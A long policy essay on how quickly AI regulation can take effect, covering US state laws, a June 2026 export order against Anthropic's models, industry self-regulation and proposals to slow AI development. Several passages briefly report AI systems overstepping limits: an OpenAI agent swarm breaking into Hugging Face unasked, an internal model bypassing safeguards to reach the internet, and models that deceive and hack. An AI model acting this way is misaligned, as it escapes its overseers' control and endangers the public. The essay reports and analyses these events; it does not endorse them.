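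New York's Act is due to apply from January 1, 2027, about 22 months after its introduction. That is nearly twice as long as California's SB 53 took, even though New York could borrow much of SB 53's text. The legislature passed the bill in three months, the governor signed it half a year later, and companies then got another year to prepare. A government in a hurry would save more time by shortening the preparation period than by speeding up the debate.

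### Congress after the midterms

Congress has passed no general law on AI, though it has passed narrow ones. Senators introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. It immediately made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave online platforms another year to set up a process for removing them. The first binding provision took eleven months from introduction, even though hardly anyone wanted to oppose the bill.

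General AI law is much harder, partly because Congress can't agree whether a federal law should replace state ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump then signed an order to curtail state AI laws, but the states carried on, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. A draft federal bill of June 2026 would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka. In October Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, still described Congress as unprepared and far from consensus. She wanted a commission to report within six months so that the new Congress would be ready to legislate (Baird, 2026, *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*).

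Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation and that some senators want a special committee on AI. Trump can veto whatever they pass, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Any bill still pending when the old Congress ends on January 3 lapses and must be reintroduced. Unless Congress acts in December, this will include the bill for a federal "kill switch" described in DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

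A serious bill introduced in January 2027 would apply around the end of that year if it moved as fast as SB 53. The AI Futures forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will probably exist by then. If the bill took as long as the EU's duties for general-purpose models, counted from the original proposal, it would apply in April 2031.

### The export order of June 2026

The fastest AI regulation so far came from the Trump administration, which had promised not to regulate AI. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of new models and, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, explicitly avoided a licensing regime. But ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license.

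On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model underneath (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the public and had filters to block dangerous hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners working on cyber defense. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Then researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around the filters. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the treasury secretary, and a 24-hour scramble followed (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026).

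The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a license before any foreign person anywhere in the world could use either model, and this applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get the models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says he gave no specifics. The company had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

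The two sides disagree about whether this was necessary. Officials told Axios that they had first asked Anthropic to hold the models back, without success. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, accused the company of refusing to fix or withdraw a product that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed only minor flaws in software. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the government has published no evidence against its results.

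Commerce could act this fast because it used an "is informed" letter. Agencies normally have to publish a draft rule and take comments. An "is informed" letter skips this and imposes a license requirement on one company immediately, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

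#### The legal doubts

It is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Someone in Toronto who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer, but the model never leaves Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department treated remote use of software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

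The government's best reply is probably that giving a foreign company access to a model is much like handing it over, because the company could reproduce the model through distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would work in court. People can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet showing that version to a foreigner in the United States is not an export under the rules.

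The rules also cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answer could contain instructions for a cyberattack. Rozenshtein considers this a plausible source of legal authority for the government. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular answers, so the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop dangerous answers.

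Lutnick also took a provision about military intelligence in a defined set of countries and applied it to the entire world. He used a 2018 power over emerging technologies that, one expert told Reuters, Commerce had never used before. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the notice and consultation process attached to that power. One of the four, Ted Lieu, co-sponsored the kill-switch bill a month later, so he evidently did not object to the government being able to shut a model down.

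Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued on June 23 after its developers in Canada lost access to the models they worked with. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential," as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*. The company dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). An order that lasts less than three weeks can end before a judge decides whether it was lawful. That question is still open here, and Commerce could send the same letter again.

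#### How the order ended

On June 26 Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

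The order got results from Anthropic and from others. When a congressman asked what would make the next company come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal." That is probably true, but those tools depend on whoever is commerce secretary, and Just Security warns that without broader safety rules the government may have only private, one-off orders to use. Rasser would rather have a permanent security-review agency.

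### Lead times compared

The June order makes regulating AI look somewhat faster than it is. Lutnick needed about a day because Congress had passed the underlying law in 2018, nearly eight years earlier. There are legal doubts about the order because that law was written for purposes that had little to do with chatbots. Congress may need two years to pass a law that creates the right emergency power, but the first order under it could still take an afternoon.

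The other lead times below start when the rule was formally proposed or when legislators added it to a bill. They leave out the months or years of preparation before that, so they are, if anything, too short.

| Rule | Work began | First bound anyone | Lead time | What it gave up for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce letter to Anthropic | June 2026 | June 2026 | About a day | Published reasons, outside review, a narrow target and a secure legal basis |
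| Amendment to the EU AI Act | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months | Mostly postponed duties instead of adding them |
| Take It Down Act | June 2024 | May 2025 | 11 months | Breadth, since it covers only intimate images |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months, or 23 counting SB 1047 | Audits, a shutdown requirement and a ban on dangerous releases |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | A ban on dangerous releases |
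| EU duties for general-purpose models | June 2023 | August 2025 | 2 years 2 months, or 4 years 3 months from the original proposal | Formal technical standards, and fines in the first year |
| EU bans | April 2021 | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months | Breadth, since they cover only a few uses |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months | Nothing; lawmakers chose to wait for standards |
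| EU duties for high-risk AI in products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months | Nothing; lawmakers chose to wait for standards |

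## The view that regulation comes too late to matter

Romero's reader thought governments were behaving as if the world still changed at a linear pace, while AI changed almost exponentially. To catch up they would have to abandon their old procedures, which the reader considered impossible. That left only the AI industry to control AI. The argument runs as follows:

1. AGI will arrive by about 2030.
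2. Binding rules on AI will take longer than that.
3. A rule that is not in force when AGI arrives has no effect.
4. Regulation will therefore make no difference to how AGI turns out.
5. If anyone can keep AI under control, it must be the companies that develop it.

The argument is strongest when it compares how quickly companies and governments can act. Companies can change how they train and release models within weeks. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised stricter safeguads as its models became more capable. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within a few months. The EU took years to impose its first duties on such models.

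Companies also know much more about their models than governments do. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026) points out that outside testers see a model only if its developer lets them, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. Expertise has moved to the companies too. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, and Congress doesn't let agencies pay civil servants that much.

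### Whether binding rules can arrive in time

The second premise was wrong as a general claim about AI rules. The reader wrote in the spring of 2023, almost seven years before 2030. Since then, the EU, California and New York have all passed laws covering the most capable models, and even the last of the EU's main duties should apply by August 2028.

The view that regulation comes too late is more plausible for rules that nobody has started on. A law begun in January 2027 would be ready by 2030 if it moved as fast as California's SB 53, but not if it took as long as the EU's bans.

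California and New York dropped the toughest provisions from their quickly passed laws because their governors objected, and the governors might have objected just as much with another five years to think about it. So even if these laws are too weak to matter, the speed with which they were passed may not be the reason.

Politics and speed are also hard to separate in Congress. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, and he called consensus "elusive" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Even if slower AI progress had kept the proposals current for longer, they would still have lacked the votes to pass.

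### What a late rule can still do

The third premise, that a rule has no effect unless it is in force when AGI arrives, is the weakest. Companies often change their behavior before a law applies to them. A model that a company starts training this year may still be on sale next year, so the company has to plan for next year's rules. Thomas wants to use this deliberately. He argues that an industry will write rules for itself if it believes the government otherwise will.

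The prospect of a law can also backfire, because a company may rush out a model to beat the deadline. And it influences companies only if they believe the law is coming. President Trump opposes federal AI legislation, which weakens the threat of it.

Regulation can also change the date of AGI. The AI Futures forecasts, for example, are based on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development, so using them to prove that the law can't slow it would be circular. Suppose a law limiting the largest training runs took effect in 2028 and delayed AGI from 2030 to 2033. That law would have to come early, but lawmakers would then have three more years to finish the other rules they were preparing.

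People will still need rules after AGI arrives. Someone will have to decide who pays when an AI doctor prescribes the wrong drug, and whether a company may own a system that can do the work of a million people. If workplaces take decades to adopt AGI, a law that takes effect in 2032 could govern most of its use.

The third premise needs the further assumption that AGI will put events beyond human control almost as soon as it arrives. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from an early arrival date. If it is true, companies would be as powerless as governments from then on.

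### Web standards and the race between companies

Even if governments are too slow, it doesn't follow that companies will do the job. As evidence that they could, the reader cited the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), crediting it with keeping the internet under control for over thirty years. The W3C's job is narrower than that. It publishes technical standards for the web, such as how to describe a page's layout to a browser, and has no legal power to make anyone follow them.

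Companies mostly follow these standards anyway, because they benefit. A browser that displayed pages differently from all the others would annoy users and web developers. Once most companies have adopted a standard, the rest do better by adopting it too.

The W3C has had much less success when a standard would cost companies money. In 2011 it began work on Do Not Track, a signal that a browser could send to ask websites not to track the user. Advertising companies make money from tracking, and most websites ignored the signal. The W3C closed the project in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted it.

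Pausing the development of a powerful model is much more like Do Not Track than like a page-layout standard. A company that pauses while its rival continues loses customers, researchers and perhaps its lead, and it pulls ahead if it continues while the rival pauses. Each company therefore does better by continuing whatever the other does, even if both would prefer a joint pause. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

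AI companies will probably adopt some safety measures without much pressure. Customers want a model that doesn't delete their files, and a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons costs a company few sales. It is less clear whether companies would adopt expensive measures on their own.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the most prominent attempt to make an expensive commitment voluntarily. It set thresholds of dangerous ability, such as being able to help make biological weapons, and the safeguards Anthropic had to have in place before its models reached each one. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause. On February 24, 2026, the company replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause.

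Anthropic gave three reasons. It had found the thresholds much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, especially because stronger models were available before such studies finished.

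The company's second reason was that the federal government had been slow to act on safety and was prioritizing competitiveness and growth. Its third was that some safeguards for future models might be impossible without help. For example, it cited a RAND report that found that no company could currently protect a model from theft by the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

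Competition was also part of the reasoning. One Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger a pause.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, but moved the stronger protection against theft by governments to its recommendations for the industry. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, though it says these goals are not "hard commitments."

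The change is especially large for AI that automates AI research. The old policy committed Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks of such a model to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 commits the company only to pursue the relevant goals in its own roadmap, although its risk reports may include some of the same information.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. The commitment was never unconditional, because a footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to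 a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they fault Anthropic for not correcting people who believed the promise was binding.

Anthropic's complaint about slow government supports the reader's low opinion of regulators. But the episode is also strong evidence against leaving control to the industry, because a company that had made safety its main selling point decided it couldn't accept the disadvantages of being cautious alone. Williams and Freund reasonably conclude that if this is a collective action problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

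### An industry regulator under government supervision

A possible middle course is to let the industry write the rules and have the government make them binding. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American brokerage firms fund and must join. FINRA writes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

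Compulsory membership deals with the weakness that undid Anthropic's commitment, because a company can't gain an advantage by staying out. Rules should also be quicker to produce if people with inside knowledge write them. The idea appeals even to some opponents of such bodies. In September 2025 the *Washington Examiner* ran an article calling for FINRA's abolition, but a year later its *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argued that a version for AI might be the best available option, because AI changes faster than federal rulemaking.

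Thomas proposed the idea in April 2026, Google adopted it in June, and Hassabis built his July proposal on it. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) then carried a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering its own plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

Nguyen and colleagues consider the form reasonable but think its success would depend on the details. They worry mainly about the regulator's independence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated, and an AI regulator funded by AI companies could have the same conflict of interest. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry, but critics worry that the public members' interests can shift over time.

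They would therefore split the work in three. Funders outside the industry would pay to define "safe" and "tested", AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of serving the public would do the testing. Steele (2026) takes a stricter view in *AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, concluding from the example of finance that self-regulators can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

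Speed and independence conflict here. Thomas expects the body to be fast because the industry would help draft its rules. Nguyen and colleagues want to keep at least the industry's money away from the most important rules. To guard against industry control, Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board and let the government impose its own rule if the industry's is inadequate. That preserves more of the speed, but it depends on a government willing to use the power.

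Nguyen and colleagues also make several recommendations about testing:

- Companies should commit to several years of funding and access together, so that they can't quietly withdraw either. The access should include models that they use only internally.
- The body should settle how to handle secrets before it has any. A finding that a model can help design a weapon is itself dangerous, and foreign spies would have every reason to target an organization with early access to every leading model.
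- It should certify a company's processes and monitor its models continuously, because there is no settled science of testing and a certificate for one version soon goes out of date.
- Allied governments and public-interest groups should have seats from the start.

Access to internal models matters most to people with short timelines. Under Hassabis's plan, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release. By then, a model could have spent months helping its developer build the next one, and a company might never release its best research model. Thomas would require models for internal use to pass safety tests as well.

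This kind of regulator would save time on every later rule, but setting it up would itself take time. Thomas says that only an act of Congress can fully establish it, by making membership compulsory and the rules binding. Until then, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, and federal agencies could buy only from companies that follow it.

#### What happened to the proposal

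The administration drafted an executive order to create such a body, but *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reports that progress had stalled by late August. On September 29, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, instead signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised internal controls, outside audits and board-level reviews. Trump called the agreement "morally binding," but nobody announced a way to enforce it. He also told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they were so complex, which is close to the reader's reason for leaving control to the industry.

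The White House published the agreement's first deadlines on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

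If the companies meet these dates, they will have gone from a promise to working standards in four months, a third of the time SB 53 took from introduction to taking effect. This supports the reader's claim that companies can move faster than legislatures. But the companies are acting under pressure from the White House, and one that finds the audits too expensive can still do what Anthropic did in February.

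Political control would be a problem for a government supervisor. Thomas wants to build one around the Commerce Department center that tests AI models. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Thomas expects any supervising agency to be under political control, since the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. He therefore relies on the industry body's board for independence, which makes the choice of its members even more important.

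### Taking more risk because time is short

Some campaigners and funders who expect AGI by 2030 think they should accept riskier strategies. They would focus on the few companies likely to build AGI rather than on national laws, and recruit senior researchers rather than undergraduates who need years of training. They would also support a useful new organization now, even with only fairly good founders, because there may be no time to find better ones.

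Whether to wait for better founders depends heavily on when AGI arrives. Suppose the available founders have a 30% chance of success, and waiting three years for better ones would raise it to 60%. If the organization is useless once AGI exists, and the chance that AGI arrives during the wait is *p*, then waiting succeeds with probability 60% × (1 − *p*), so it is the better option only if *p* is below 50%. LEAP's experts put the chance of AGI by 2030 well under 20%, so a funder who agrees with them should wait. The AI Futures forecasts already put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%, so a funder who shares that view should probably start now.

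The example covers only projects that might fail, but some projects could also do harm. A campaign to warn the public about AGI might convince governments that it is powerful without convincing them that it is dangerous, and so draw them into the race. If AGI then took until 2045, everyone would live with the result for a long time. This gamble looks good mainly to someone almost certain that AGI will come early, and the forecasters' own ranges don't justify that certainty.

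One fair reply is that a small organization can't prepare for every possible date and has to pick one. That reasoning doesn't apply to large funders, who can back some projects that would produce results by 2028 and others that would take until 2040.

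## The view that short timelines call for laws that slow AI development

Suppose AI becomes able to do catastrophic damage at the end of 2028, and the safeguards against that damage are ready at the end of 2029. People would be in danger for a year. A law that slowed AI development by a year would prevent this, even if nobody finished the safeguards any sooner. If dangerous AI were not due until 2045, the safeguards would be ready anyway, and the same law would only delay a useful technology. Someone who shares the timeline of Romero's reader can therefore conclude that regulation matters more because time is short.

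A short timeline also changes what the law should do. The EU's duties for high-risk systems had to wait for technical standards, but a limit on how fast companies develop new models can come before researchers and lawmakers have settled what counts as a safe model, and it gives them more time to do so.

The argument fails if researchers can learn to control a powerful model only by studying it, because slowing the model then also slows the safeguards, and the dangerous year comes later. Dario Amodei thinks this was a good reason not to pause in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down to study the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers have plenty to study. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment (making AI systems behave as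 people intend) could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

### From an open letter to draft legislation

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei was already complaining in June 2026 that government moved too slowly. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The rules Anthropic proposed that month focused on transparency and testing. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator, and an agency could block risky models.

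In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The signers wanted governments to be able to slow AI down but did not say when they should do it. "Pacing" here means slowing AI on purpose and is unrelated to the pacing problem.

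Amodei went further on September 12 with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Two things had convinced him. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. The damage was small, but he feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

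He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with governments' help where competition law might prevent such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

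Parekh recounts that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the plan within hours, but Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it and Washington called it a hoax. Others distrusted Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. He doubted that the industry should police itself.

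That is a strong objection to letting companies set the pace by agreement, but a weaker one to a law that someone else enforces. Amodei outlined such a law in a second essay on November 30. A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, published a proposal for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as companies proved their safeguards. According to Parekh, the proposal gave government no role and named no means of enforcement.

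### Amodei's five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law based on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

Under the risk-assessment rule, a company would have to assess the dangers of a frontier model each time it started training the model or using it internally. It would also have to publicly disclose serious incidents. Most existing rules apply when a company releases a model, but an unreleased model can be stolen or misbehave inside the company. Tying the assessment to each new model improves on Anthropic's June proposal of a report every six months, because six months is a long time at the current pace of progress.

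Under the second principle, government agencies or testers they license would check frontier models for biological, cyber and national security risks and for the risk of losing control of them. The government could stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it. Parekh thinks this comes close to requiring a license to train models. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials can't make arbitrary decisions in secret. What happened to his company in June could fairly be described as such a decision.

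Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports giving the government this power, but doubts that any process can prevent disputes over its use. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) takes the view that the science of risk assessment is so immature that two competent testers could look at the same model and disagree about whether it was safe to train its successor. He would still rather have the government make that judgment than the company that profits from it.

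Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. Bank supervisors already work this way. The evaluators would check that the company's safety practices are adequate and that it follows them. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has let in METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The other principles depend on this one, because a rule about internal models is of little use if nobody outside the company can see them.

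Amodei's speed limit, the most original of the five, would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei points out that recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of activities. At one end, AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build its own, with no human involvement or understanding. AI can't do that yet, but Amodei thinks it may be able to soon, and that no company should allow it.

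A common legal objection to banning recursive self-improvement is that, without a clear definition, it's uncertain what the ban would prohibit. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether it would cover a coding agent that improves a training program, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. The waiting period avoids some of these questions because it depends on the model's age rather than on how much of the research the model does.

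But the law would still have to say what makes a model "significantly" more capable and which research makes future models more capable. A company could release ten small improvements and argue that none was significant. It could also label a project as safety research even though the results would help it build a more capable model.

The last principle, pacing, concerns the overall speed of development. In September Amodei suggested two ways to control it. One was to limit the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. The other was to block models that reach certain thresholds of ability unless their safety and security have improved to match. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a limit on computing power slows careful and careless companies alike. Johnson reports that Amodei would let a federal body, the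 Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is necessary.

Amodei would let states pass stricter rules. He also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obey every regulation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points, though he would accept a single federal rule on narrower matters such as deepfakes.

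### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a short version of the speed limit. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Staff can still use it for safety and security work. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and wants the law to require one four to six times as long.

The company has also postponed pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that it will use the time to improve alignment and protect the model's parameters from theft. Separately, it has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to safety and security work in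 recent months, and is now moving more than 100 others.

No incident prompted Anthropic's training delay. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) notes that OpenAI, by contrast, delayed training its most powerful models in September because an internal model had bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of Anthropic's lead if its nearest rival were three months behind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected the delay to cost Anthropic much.

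The delay may not achieve much either. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, postponing one pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers will keep working during those six weeks, so the run will probably start with better methods than it would have had in November.

In the same model, a 14-day wait causes a longer delay if a company repeats it after every new AI system. It delays a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The second delay is longer because AI does a growing share of the research, so each wait holds back more of it.

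Olle Häggström, who writes the newsletter Crunch Time for Humanity, thinks Amodei's offer is barely worth discussing and would rather stop AI development than slow it. In September he compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changes the 50 to 85. He supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from being unable to stop its AI from taking control. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then delay that point by 84 days.

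Häggström's estimate is generous to Anthropic, since he assumes no progress happens during each wait. He is right that 14 days is far too short to solve anything. But his criticism applies much less to a law. Amodei proposes a much longer wait for the whole industry, so rivals couldn't overtake a company while it waited. Häggström doesn't accept competition as an excuse, because he thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do. Anthropic plainly won't do that, which gives even someone who shares his opinion of the company a reason to want a law.

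### Limits on computing power for research

The AI Futures Project prefers the method that Amodei has moved away from. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, reason that any measure that really slows AI has to reduce something that goes into developing it, such as computing power or labor, or make companies use it less efficiently. They would begin by finding out where the computing power goes:

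1. Each company logs every job that runs on its chips, including who ran it, which model and data it used, and how many hours of chip time it took.
2. The company converts these hours into a common unit, because some chips are much faster than others. It then uses a mixture of AI and human reviewers to separate the work that makes models more capable from everything else.
3. It publishes the share that went to each purpose, and an independent auditor checks the figures.

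In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. Some of the customer work also feeds back into training, which brings the capability share to 66%. If a regulator capped that share at 20%, the company could more than double the share for customers, to 51%, and nearly triple the share for other research, including safety, to 11%.

The disclosures would be useful even under Amodei's plan. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company that had promised to wait 90 days could secretly use its new model on chips that nobody was watching. An auditor who knows what all the chips are doing can catch this. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation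 has proposed a related rule, which would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

#### How much a cap would delay

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (a very rapid rise in AI ability driven by recursive self-improvement) by about a year. They published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail. The estimate assumes that the cap starts early and that companies comply, and the length of the delay must depend on how much those companies spend on capability research now.

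Cotra interpreted METR's findings at Anthropic by assuming that research depends on labor and computing power, and the same assumption allows a rough check here. A cut from 66% to 15% would leave a company with 23% of its previous computing power for capability research. If the cut affected only experiments, research would slow to about half its former speed, because the square root of 0.23 is 0.48. But AI researchers run on the same chips. If they did nearly all the work and the company had to cut their number in the same proportion, research would slow to about a quarter of its former speed.

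The slowdown would also weaken over time, because the cap limits a share of companies' computing power, not an amount. If their total computing power keeps tripling every year, 15% of it will equal 66% of today's total after about 16 months. A delay of about a year is therefore believable, but a regulator who wanted a longer one would have to keep lowering the cap.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
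|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run postponed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks |
| Same | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months |
| Same | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
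| 15% cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

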